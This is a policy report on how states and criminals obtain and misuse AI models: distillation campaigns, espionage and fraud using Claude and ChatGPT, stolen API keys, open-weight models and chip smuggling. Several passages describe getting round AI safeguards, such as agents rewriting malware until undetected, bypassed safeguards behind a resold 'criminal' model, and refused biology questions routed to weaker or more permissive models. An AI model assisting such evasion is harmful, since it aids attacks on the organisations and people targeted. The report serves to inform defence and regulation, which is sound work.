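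To defend against distillation, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users and look for suspicious patterns of requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But a 90% cut to the Alibaba campaign would leave 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as the 16 million that Anthropic attributed to all the Chinese campaigns it disclosed in February. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards. China also has a gray market of resellers who provide access to Claude through other countries.

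Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that company defenses will not deter Chinese labs and that the government should act. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts they can be stopped at all. A regulator could at least make companies report large distillation campaigns, so that the next company recognizes the same customer sooner. According to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing such information since the spring through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. A law could make this sharing permanent and extend it to companies that would rather not admit they were fooled.

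A regulator could also require developers to verify who their biggest customers are, or to reserve their strongest models for customers they know. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, the researcher Helen Toner described a trade-off between blocking misuse and keeping products easy to use (Toner 2026). The June restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which left every customer without access, was an extreme case. Checks on a few thousand very large accounts would burden honest customers much less, though a campaign spread over many small accounts could evade them.

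### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia's largest bank, Sber, and the Russian internet company Yandex have both built families of language models, but none of these models ranks in the top fifty.

Russian intelligence has also used American models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an espionage operation that it links to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operators used Claude throughout, from choosing targets and sending deceptive emails to sorting stolen data. When security software detected their malware, AI agents rewrote it until it went undetected. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operators stole whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components.

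The group did all this with Claude models on general sale, not Anthropic's most capable ones. Koonin's phrase about a credit card and a cloud account fairly describes this operation, though it badly understates what training a frontier model takes. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state did the same in 2025. It had Claude carry out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work in an attack on about 30 organizations, and got into a few of them.

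Much less is publicly known about Iran and North Korea. Iran showed a prototype of a national AI platform in 2025, and North Korean scientists publish research on machine learning, but neither country is known to have trained a model near the frontier. Their use of foreign models is better documented. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft said they had closed accounts belonging to groups linked to Iran, North Korea, Russia and China, which had used the models for research, translation and simple coding. Google reported in January 2025 that, of the government-backed hackers it tracked, Iranian groups used its Gemini models the most. That August, Anthropic described North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies, earning salaries that helped fund the regime.

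North Korea also shows why money is only part of the problem for a sanctioned state. The $1.5 billion it stole from Bybit would pay for Halden's training run more than three times over at rental prices. But North Korea can't rent 100,000 chips under its own name, and it would struggle to buy, power and repair that many at home, so its abilities are much better suited to stealing a model than to training one.

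Developers' customer records are probably a regulator's most useful tool against these three countries at present. The regulator could require developers to look for accounts run by hostile states, close them and warn the authorities, which Anthropic says it already does voluntarily. In the Russian case, these steps came after the group had already stolen data from its targets, so the speed of detection matters as much as the duty to report. A group that loses its account can also switch to a downloaded model, which it runs on its own machines where no company monitors it.

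## How criminals get and use dangerous models

A criminal gang has even less reason than North Korea to train a frontier model, because it can use somebody else's. Even models sold as "criminal" may run on other developers' models. Google reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, which its sellers advertise as an independent model, runs on commercial models whose safeguards they have bypassed.

Most of the public evidence comes from AI companies that investigate misuse of their own products. These companies publish the cases they find notable and can't see what people do with a downloaded model, so the record is most complete for crimes that a company was in a position to stop.

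### Accounts with AI companies

Many of the documented cases are old frauds done with less labor. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, translation and impersonation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers prompted ChatGPT to write some messages and left others to an automated chatbot. Other users posed as law firms and US officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). OpenAI banned the accounts.

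A larger case shows how much labor a model can save. An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps and told customers they were talking to real people. Anthropic found that over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in the name of more than 4,700 invented people, to at least 25,000 users. A person typing one message a minute for 80 hours over those two weeks would write 4,800, so the studio would have needed about 490 full-time writers. It hired some people, mainly for video calls.

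Claude almost never refused, because each conversation looked like ordinary role-play and showed neither the deception nor the charges. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the same difficulty with requests to translate a text, change some code or build a website, which may be innocent or part of a crime. A company therefore has to look for patterns across many accounts. Most of the dating studio's accounts came through Chinese resellers, which Anthropic tries to detect anyway. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted Apple and Google, whose stores carried the apps.

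Intrusion is the other well-documented crime. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations and then threatened to publish it. Another criminal, who seemed unable to write working malware without Claude's help, sold ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) for $400 to $1,200. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) covers users who were building tools to steal passwords and evade detection. OpenAI linked them to Russian-speaking gangs because they had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for those gangs.

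The company can stop this kind of misuse by checking who customers are when they sign up, or by noticing later what they are doing. A regulator can require both and make companies warn each other. The police usually get involved after somebody has lost money. In February 2025, for example, Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16, accusing them of breaking into accounts at the phone company Rakuten Mobile with a program they had written with ChatGPT's help.

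### Stolen and resold access

Businesses that build a commercial model into their own software connect to it with an API key, a code that works like a password. Developers often leave these keys in apps and public code by mistake. A thief who finds one can sell it or use the model to run attacks, and the AI company will bill the owner and record the owner as the user.

Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding payment, have used AI agents to steal data and login credentials on a large scale, according to Anthropic. One French-speaking affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and passwords. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its business customers. The second affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly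 all of this work. When the affiliates found a victim's key to an AI model, they used it for their next attacks, and one stolen key lasted them about three weeks.

In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys. The activist targeted 42 organizations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14 of them. One break-in yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist then used Claude to build a dark web search engine that let anyone search by name for people linked to a political movement. Anthropic thinks such a campaign would have required several skilled people a year earlier.

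Anthropic can't know what these people would have done without Claude. It says their methods were mostly familiar, such as using stolen passwords and attacking unpatched machines, and that AI mainly made attacks cheaper. This is still a serious change, because a small hospital or charity that wasn't worth a week of a skilled hacker's time may be worth attacking if AI can do the work in an hour.

Criminals who don't want to steal a key can buy access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes services that open accounts automatically, use up the free trials and sell anonymous access to the most capable paid models. Sellers sometimes cheat their buyers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude, but passed requests to a different model and stole customers' login details.

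Identity checks work poorly against stolen keys, because the key's owner has already passed the checks. The owner can cancel the key and the AI company can block it, but only after one of them notices unusual use. A regulator could require spending limits and alerts, which would give thieves less time than the three weeks ShinyHunters got from one key.

A license for frontier models would have done little to prevent any of these crimes. The criminals in Anthropic's report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Fable or Mythos, and a regulator would probably have approved the weaker models for sale. But some criminals want the strongest models. A Russian-speaking gang that used to rob hotel-booking companies attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It didn't reach the model, but it got keys from a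 vendor's system for evaluating AI. A law that requires outside testing gives such gangs more targets, so the testers also need good security.

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals planning a mass attack had found a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The flaw let anyone with a valid password skip the second login step of a popular administration tool. Google is confident that an AI model helped the criminals, partly because their code was full of textbook explanations and contained an invented severity score. Google doesn't think the model was its own, and nobody outside the gang knows which one it was. Google warned the software's maker and may have prevented the attack, without any help from the company whose model the criminals used. If they were using a downloaded model, that company could not have helped.

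### Open-weight models

When a company sells access to a model, it can monitor requests, block some of them, ban customers and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, explains why a company permanently loses these controls when it publishes the weights. The filters and monitoring run on the company's computers, so they don't cover copies run elsewhere. The company can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but those refusals depend on the weights, which anyone with a copy can alter. If the company later finds a danger and deletes its own copy, the others still work and people can keep sharing them.

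The delay between closed and open-weight models therefore determines how long defenders have to prepare. It is about three months by the latest general measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

Open-weight models are further behind closed ones at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that the best open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

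AISI's first test was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, the earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. The network had no defenders watching it, so a real one would be harder to attack. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

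*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train their models on questions like those in a public test, so the public-test estimates may be too short.

Past delays also may not predict the next one. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open-weight models stayed six or seven months behind, one of them would have matched those two in October or November. AISI warned that it couldn't tell from its results whether that would happen.

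Open-weight models can already do harm. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw it repairs. For six Firefox releases, the model turned such fixes into working attacks that needed one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. Software makers can respond by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them, whether or not the model stays available.

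Z.ai knew that the model was dangerous. It delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That is enough time for some urgent repairs, but short compared with the six or seven months that had passed since closed models reached the same level.

A small gang would struggle to run the largest open-weight models on its own machines. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On the index the article cites, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 below. Most criminals who want the strongest open-weight model must therefore rent machines or pay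 a company that hosts it. The host then has a chance to notice them, and regulators can set rules for the host.

Renting the model doesn't cost much, though. In AISI's network test, a full attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was less capable. Hardware also becomes less of an obstacle over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

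| Route | Who can stop it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Account under a false name | The AI company | At sign-up or during use |
| Stolen key | The key's owner or the AI company | After one of them notices the extra use |
| Reseller | The AI company, or police where the reseller operates | During use |
| Open-weight model on rented machines | The hosting company | During use, if it monitors its customers |
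| Open-weight model on the criminal's own machines | The developer or its government | Only before release |

Police can arrest a criminal who used any of these routes if they can identify and reach him, but nobody can cut off his access to a model he got by the last route.

### Biological and chemical weapons

There is much less public evidence that criminals use AI for biological or chemical weapons. The closest police cases involve explosives. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the model had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings.

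In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of biological research that could support a weapons program. The users were working scientists, some in state programs, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. They hid their locations to use Claude. One was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, which Anthropic thinks provided mostly clerical help.

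One platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate. It used a competitor's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. A regulator could remove the more permissive domestic alternatives by setting the same minimum safeguards for every company it can reach, but open-weight models would still be available.

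Most of the other evidence comes from tests of models' knowledge and of whether they help beginners. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Excellent advice may be of little use to somebody who can't carry it out, so researchers have also run randomized trials.

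*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest trial in a real laboratory, held in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 beginners tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from genetic material. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

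Beginners gain far more from AI in computer-based work than in the laboratory. In another trial published in 2026, by researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio, beginners with AI models were about four times as accurate on biology questions and planning tasks as beginners who had only the internet. So in 2025, practical laboratory skill was still a real obstacle. Models have improved much since then, so this is weak evidence about what a beginner could do with the models of late 2026. An attacker also needs materials, and screening DNA orders is one way to deny them.

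### Should governments restrict open weights?

Bengio argued in 2023 that cutting the number of people with access to a dangerous system by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the chance of catastrophe by almost as much. Suppose a million people can use a model that could cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. If only 1,000 people have access, it is about 0.1%. This assumes that the people who lose access are as dangerous as those who keep it. In practice, the benefit could be smaller, because determined criminals will try hardest to get around the limit, or larger, because careful identity checks might exclude many of them.

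Defenders of open weights reply that many people who mean no harm depend on them. AISI lists among the advantages that users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model, and build on it without fear that its developer will change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, needs access to the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples from places that the large companies serve badly. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease on phones without a signal, and a public consortium in Switzerland has trained a national model and published all of it. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

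Governments outside the United States have another reason to want open weights. The June restriction on Fable 5 left all its foreign users without access, but no government can take away a model that a Swiss hospital has already downloaded. For the same reason, no government can withdraw a published model that turns out to be dangerous, so a rule can't protect the hospital's access and also make publication reversible.

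The two sides also disagree about whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which defended itself with an open-weight model in July, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, thinks this is overstated, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both can be right, because Hugging Face has skilled engineers who can deploy a new model in hours and most hospitals don't. Giving security teams early access to closed models with fewer restrictions would meet much of Delangue's need, though someone would have to decide which teams qualify.

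Criminals can also use open-weight models released abroad. According to Tom's Hardware, eight of the 10 models that developers used most in August on OpenRouter, a service that connects them to hundreds of models, were open-weight, and seven of those came from China. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer and decided against it. A ban on publishing them in the United States would have left the Chinese models available. Banning downloads would have hurt law-abiding businesses, and criminals could have ignored the ban.

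The effect of a national restriction depends on how the domestic model compares with the best one already available for download. In December, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, Raschka found that Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Unless Ergo is unusually good at something dangerous or much easier to run, stopping Amazon from publishing it would have denied criminals very little. If an American company planned to publish a model six months ahead of every other open-weight model, delaying its release could give defenders up to six months to fix the flaws the model can find. A regulator could therefore test open-weight models before release and hold back only those with a dangerous ability that no downloadable model already provides. This would allow Ergo and almost everything that universities and small countries publish. Only the Chinese government,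 however, could stop Moonshot AI from publishing a model with the same dangerous ability as one held back.

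## Controlling the chips

Moonshot AI answers to Beijing, but it seems to depend partly on American hardware. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said this summer that the company had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). American export law can set conditions on where those chips go and who uses them, so Washington has some influence over a developer it can't regulate.

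Washington has this influence because so few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies worldwide, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers. Chips are also harder to move secretly than model weights, which can be sent over the internet. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity for months.

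Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chip controls therefore matter most for states and companies that want to train frontier models, and do very little to stop a gang from renting eight chips to run a downloaded model.

### Export licenses

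Since October 2022, companies have needed a license from the US Commerce Department to sell advanced AI chips to China. The department tightened the rules a year later, and the government has alternated between loosening and tightening them since. The rules now bar sales of Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell and Rubin lines. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell, and the government takes 25% of the sales.

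A license requirement stops a sale only if officials are willing to refuse the license. By May 11 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. Nvidia had also asked Alibaba and ByteDance to comment on the proposed license conditions, and its top lawyer passed their views to US officials, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). It isn't clear whether the department changed anything as a result.

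When regulators are willing to enforce it, the export license requirement works well against open sales, since Nvidia could hardly hide a shipment of 100,000 Blackwells to Tencent. A buyer who can't get a license has to use a front company in another country, which orders the chips and sends them on.

### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most careful public estimate, puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts a faster chip as several of Nvidia's H100s. That would be about a third of China's total. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

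The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. The cases that prosecutors and journalists have described add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators find about a quarter of all diversion, which would put the total at 1.1 million. If they find 80%, the total would be 350,000. Epoch AI then reduces the figure, since some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and combines it with a second estimate based on the number of Chinese dealers and how much each one sells. The dealers are fairly easy to find because selling these chips isn't illegal in China.

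Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. SemiAnalysis thinks that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts has reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. That could be 1.5 million chips or more, well above Epoch AI's central estimate, but SemiAnalysis hasn't published its count.

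Even with evasion on this scale, the controls are still useful. Smugglers charge for the risk, and in one case in Epoch AI's data, servers worth about $50 million resold for $103 million. A lab that pays double gets half as many chips for its money, and it can't easily get help from Nvidia when the chips break.

### Recent prosecutions

The largest case began in March 2026, when US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other men. They accuse the three of selling about $2.5 billion of servers to a front company in Southeast Asia. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against treating that whole sum as smuggled, because the indictment describes specific shipments to China worth about $510 million, all within a few weeks in spring 2025. The men, who are presumed innocent, allegedly filled the front company's racks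 with dummy servers and moved identification labels onto them before inspectors arrived.

On October 1 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, over servers worth more than $300 million that allegedly went to China through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people of arranging to export 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The paperwork listed Japan as the destination, but 74 of the servers reached China.

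Houston businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. Investigators traced more than $50 million of the funding to wire transfers from China.

These cases usually reached court a year or more after the chips had left. Prosecution can break up a network and deter others, but it doesn't bring back the chips.

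### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang's testimony

Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it could account for about 86,000. Some of the other 50,000 may have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows that none went to China. But the Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed on suspicion of smuggling since 2024, and the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. On November 23, 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its export blacklist.

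Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Los Angeles Times, *‘I need to be more careful’*, 2026). He blamed a long supply chain in which Nvidia's customers have customers of their own. In November 2025, he had told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China.

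Huang denied that Nvidia had broken export law or knowingly diverted chips. He said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any but was still investigating. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after some inspections of its shipments were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Senators also asked about his affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials reportedly consider a Chinese asset. He said he did not believe she was a spy, and China denies that she is. Prosecutors have brought no public charges against her.

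Whatever the investigators conclude, Nvidia's own count was 50,000 chips short at one of its largest customers in Southeast Asia. The government took about two years, possibly longer, to blacklist that customer after opening its investigation.

### Checks on cloud customers

Chinese developers can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the investor Stephen Wu told AFP. Chinese engineers have carried hard drives full of training data to Malaysia and trained models there on rented Nvidia servers, a mostly legal practice, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025). The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese companies would have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, as reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит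 санкции США через облака*. The 2026 figure is more than a fifth of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents the institute thinks China can use in total.

That forecast came before a Commerce rule that took effect on November 19 and requires suppliers to get a license for certain shipments to overseas data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, adds that an operator may also need a license before it starts serving such a company with chips it already has.

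The rule can catch a large customer that rents under its own name. But a developer that needs 100,000 chips could rent them through a Singaporean startup with a hidden Chinese owner, or through 50 startups that take 2,000 each. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another Washington think tank, wants providers to check both who their customers are and who owns them. A provider with unused capacity has little reason to investigate its customers unless it might lose its own supply of chips.

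Nobody knows yet how often customers get around the new rule. Even before the rule, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* listed remote access as one of the two biggest unknowns in its estimate of China's computing power.

A finished model may also show what hardware its developer used. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analyzed the published weights of Chinese models and found signs of Blackwell chips in Moonshot's K3 releases and DeepSeek's V4 models. The weights can't show whether the chips were in Shanghai or in a Malaysian data center, where using them may have been legal. The method also works only on models with public weights.

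### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act, one of the bills now before Congress, would have the Commerce Department require advanced chips sold abroad to carry some means of tracking their location or monitoring inventory. One way to track location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which only that chip can produce because it holds a secret key. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the round trip from a server in Johor, in southern Malaysia, takes no more than 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. The round trip to a chip in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometers from Johor, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

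This would catch the dummy-server trick, because a dummy can't answer the question. Smugglers can add delay to a signal but can't remove it, so a chip in Shanghai can't appear to be in Johor. They could try to extract the key from the chip and put it in a machine in Malaysia, but that takes considerable skill. It would be simpler to disconnect the chip from the internet. The seller would then know which customer to visit, although some honest customers also keep their chips offline.

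Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might be infeasible. On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show auditors where the chips are. The requirement is too new for anyone to know how often customers will evade it. It works only if customers run the software, and it will not help locate the hundreds of thousands of chips that have probably reached China already.

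### A register of chips

A register would give each advanced chip an identity number and record every change of owner. Belfield suggests combining the register with random audits, and making a company's access to more chips depend on its compliance. A regulator could then notice a shortfall like Megaspeed's without relying on the seller to count the chips.

Inspectors can detect secret sales without looking at every chip. Suppose a company has registered 10,000 chips and secretly sold 500 of them, or 5%. If an inspector spent a morning checking 60 chips picked at random from the register, the chance of finding at least one missing would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

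That assumes the inspector can get in and can recognize a real chip. The Supermicro defendants allegedly defeated inspections by moving labels, so an inspector should send a query to the chip itself and check the response. A company can also refuse entry, as apparently happened with some Megaspeed shipments, or close down and reopen under another name. By the time an audit finds that chips are missing, they may be in another country. No government runs a full register of this kind, so there is no record of how often it would fail.

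### Finding a data center from above

Koonin's claim that AI development leaves no detectable signature can be tested with arithmetic. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 113,000 of the company's Ascend chips and a computing load of 170 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including the surrounding equipment. SemiAnalysis's August 2025 count of the chillers at Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, gives a similar figure of about 1.8 kilowatts. The table uses 1.5 kilowatts per chip for power and the speed of an H100 for training times.

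| | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.5 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| American homes that use as much | about 1,250 | about 125,000 |
| Time to train Koonin's 70-billion-parameter model, if it takes as much computing as Llama 3 | 9 months | under 3 days |
| Time to train Halden's frontier model | 24 years | 87 days |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could sit in an ordinary warehouse or part of a university building. Nobody would notice it from the air, and its electricity bill would look like that of a large office block. So Koonin is right about his own example but wrong about frontier training. A cluster that uses as much power as a city needs a substation and backup generators. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so the cluster also needs rows of cooling equipment.

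Epoch AI worked out the size of the Horinger site largely from satellite images. It counted and measured the cooling equipment to estimate how much heat the buildings can give off, and from that how much power they use. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI checked the result against the substation and backup generators. Analysts could also tell when a building started operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists water vapor above the cooling towers, parked cars and colored smears from spinning fans among the signs of activity. The smears appear because satellites photograph different colors at slightly different moments.

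Epoch AI used this evidence to estimate in November that Horinger, one of China's largest AI sites, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the United States (81,000 H100-equivalents against 1.1 million). Analysts can also use this method to catch owners who exaggerate. Tom's Hardware reported that images showed cooling for only about 350 megawatts at Colossus 2 when the site was supposed to have reached a gigawatt.

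Huawei had announced the Horinger site, so analysts knew where to look. A secret project would be harder to find. A government could hide it beside an aluminum smelter, which uses even more power, or underground, releasing the heat into a river. China might manage this once or twice, but North Korea would have much more trouble finding 150 spare megawatts. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how many large sites have escaped notice. The Institute for Progress wants those agencies to develop better ways of monitoring foreign computing power.

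Koonin's comparison with an advertising data center is partly right. Analysts could distinguish two zones at Horinger that had the dense cooling AI chips need from a third that lacked it, so an ordinary data center does look different. But an inspector would have to go inside to learn whether AI chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, because analysts can't see that from above.

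### What weakens the controls over time

Frontier training is getting easier to detect, because the power of the largest single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. But training that only matches earlier models is getting harder to detect. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a model that takes 100,000 chips today will take only 1,000 of the same chips in about 53 months, and a state could train it in a warehouse. Chip controls can delay outsiders' access to a dangerous ability by some years, but they can't prevent it permanently.

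Splitting a training run across many sites could make even a frontier run hard to see by satellite. A hundred sites of 1,000 chips would each look unremarkable. But chips in training must constantly exchange results, and long distances slow that exchange. In December 2025 China opened a research network across 40 cities that supposedly reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data center, but the figure comes from a company blog post, Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, and is hard to take at face value. A developer who spreads the chips out still has to buy just as many, so registers and location checks would still work even if satellites missed the sites.

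Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it use more computing power on each problem, or by running many copies together. Limits on training don't cover this. The copies don't need fast connections to each other, so their owner can run them in small data centers on weaker chips. Running models still takes a lot of hardware, though. ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis estimates that China needs at least 431,000 H100-equivalents to serve its users and only 128,000 for training.

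China's own chips would eventually end American influence. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Huawei says its next training chip will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. For now, Huawei can't make nearly enough chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Without foreign memory, Huawei's share could fall to about 1% by 2028.

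Jensen Huang has suggested that China could make up for weak chips by linking more of them together, since it has plenty of energy. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China's chips are too few as well as too weak. Huawei will make only 300,000 to 600,000 of its best widely available chip this year, and that chip is slightly worse for training than the H20, which Nvidia deliberately weakened for the Chinese market.

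### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Huang also argues that export controls hurt the United States in the long run. If Chinese labs can't buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, which then earns the money and experience to improve. China ends up with an industry that Washington can't influence, and American companies lose a large market.

This argument has some merit. A guaranteed set of customers is valuable to any chipmaker, and Chinese labs that once ignored Huawei's awkward software now have a reason to help fix it. But the argument depends on Beijing being content to rely on Nvidia if Washington allowed it, and recent events suggest otherwise. When the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, the Chinese government restricted imports of the chip. It has reportedly also been reluctant to let companies buy the H200.

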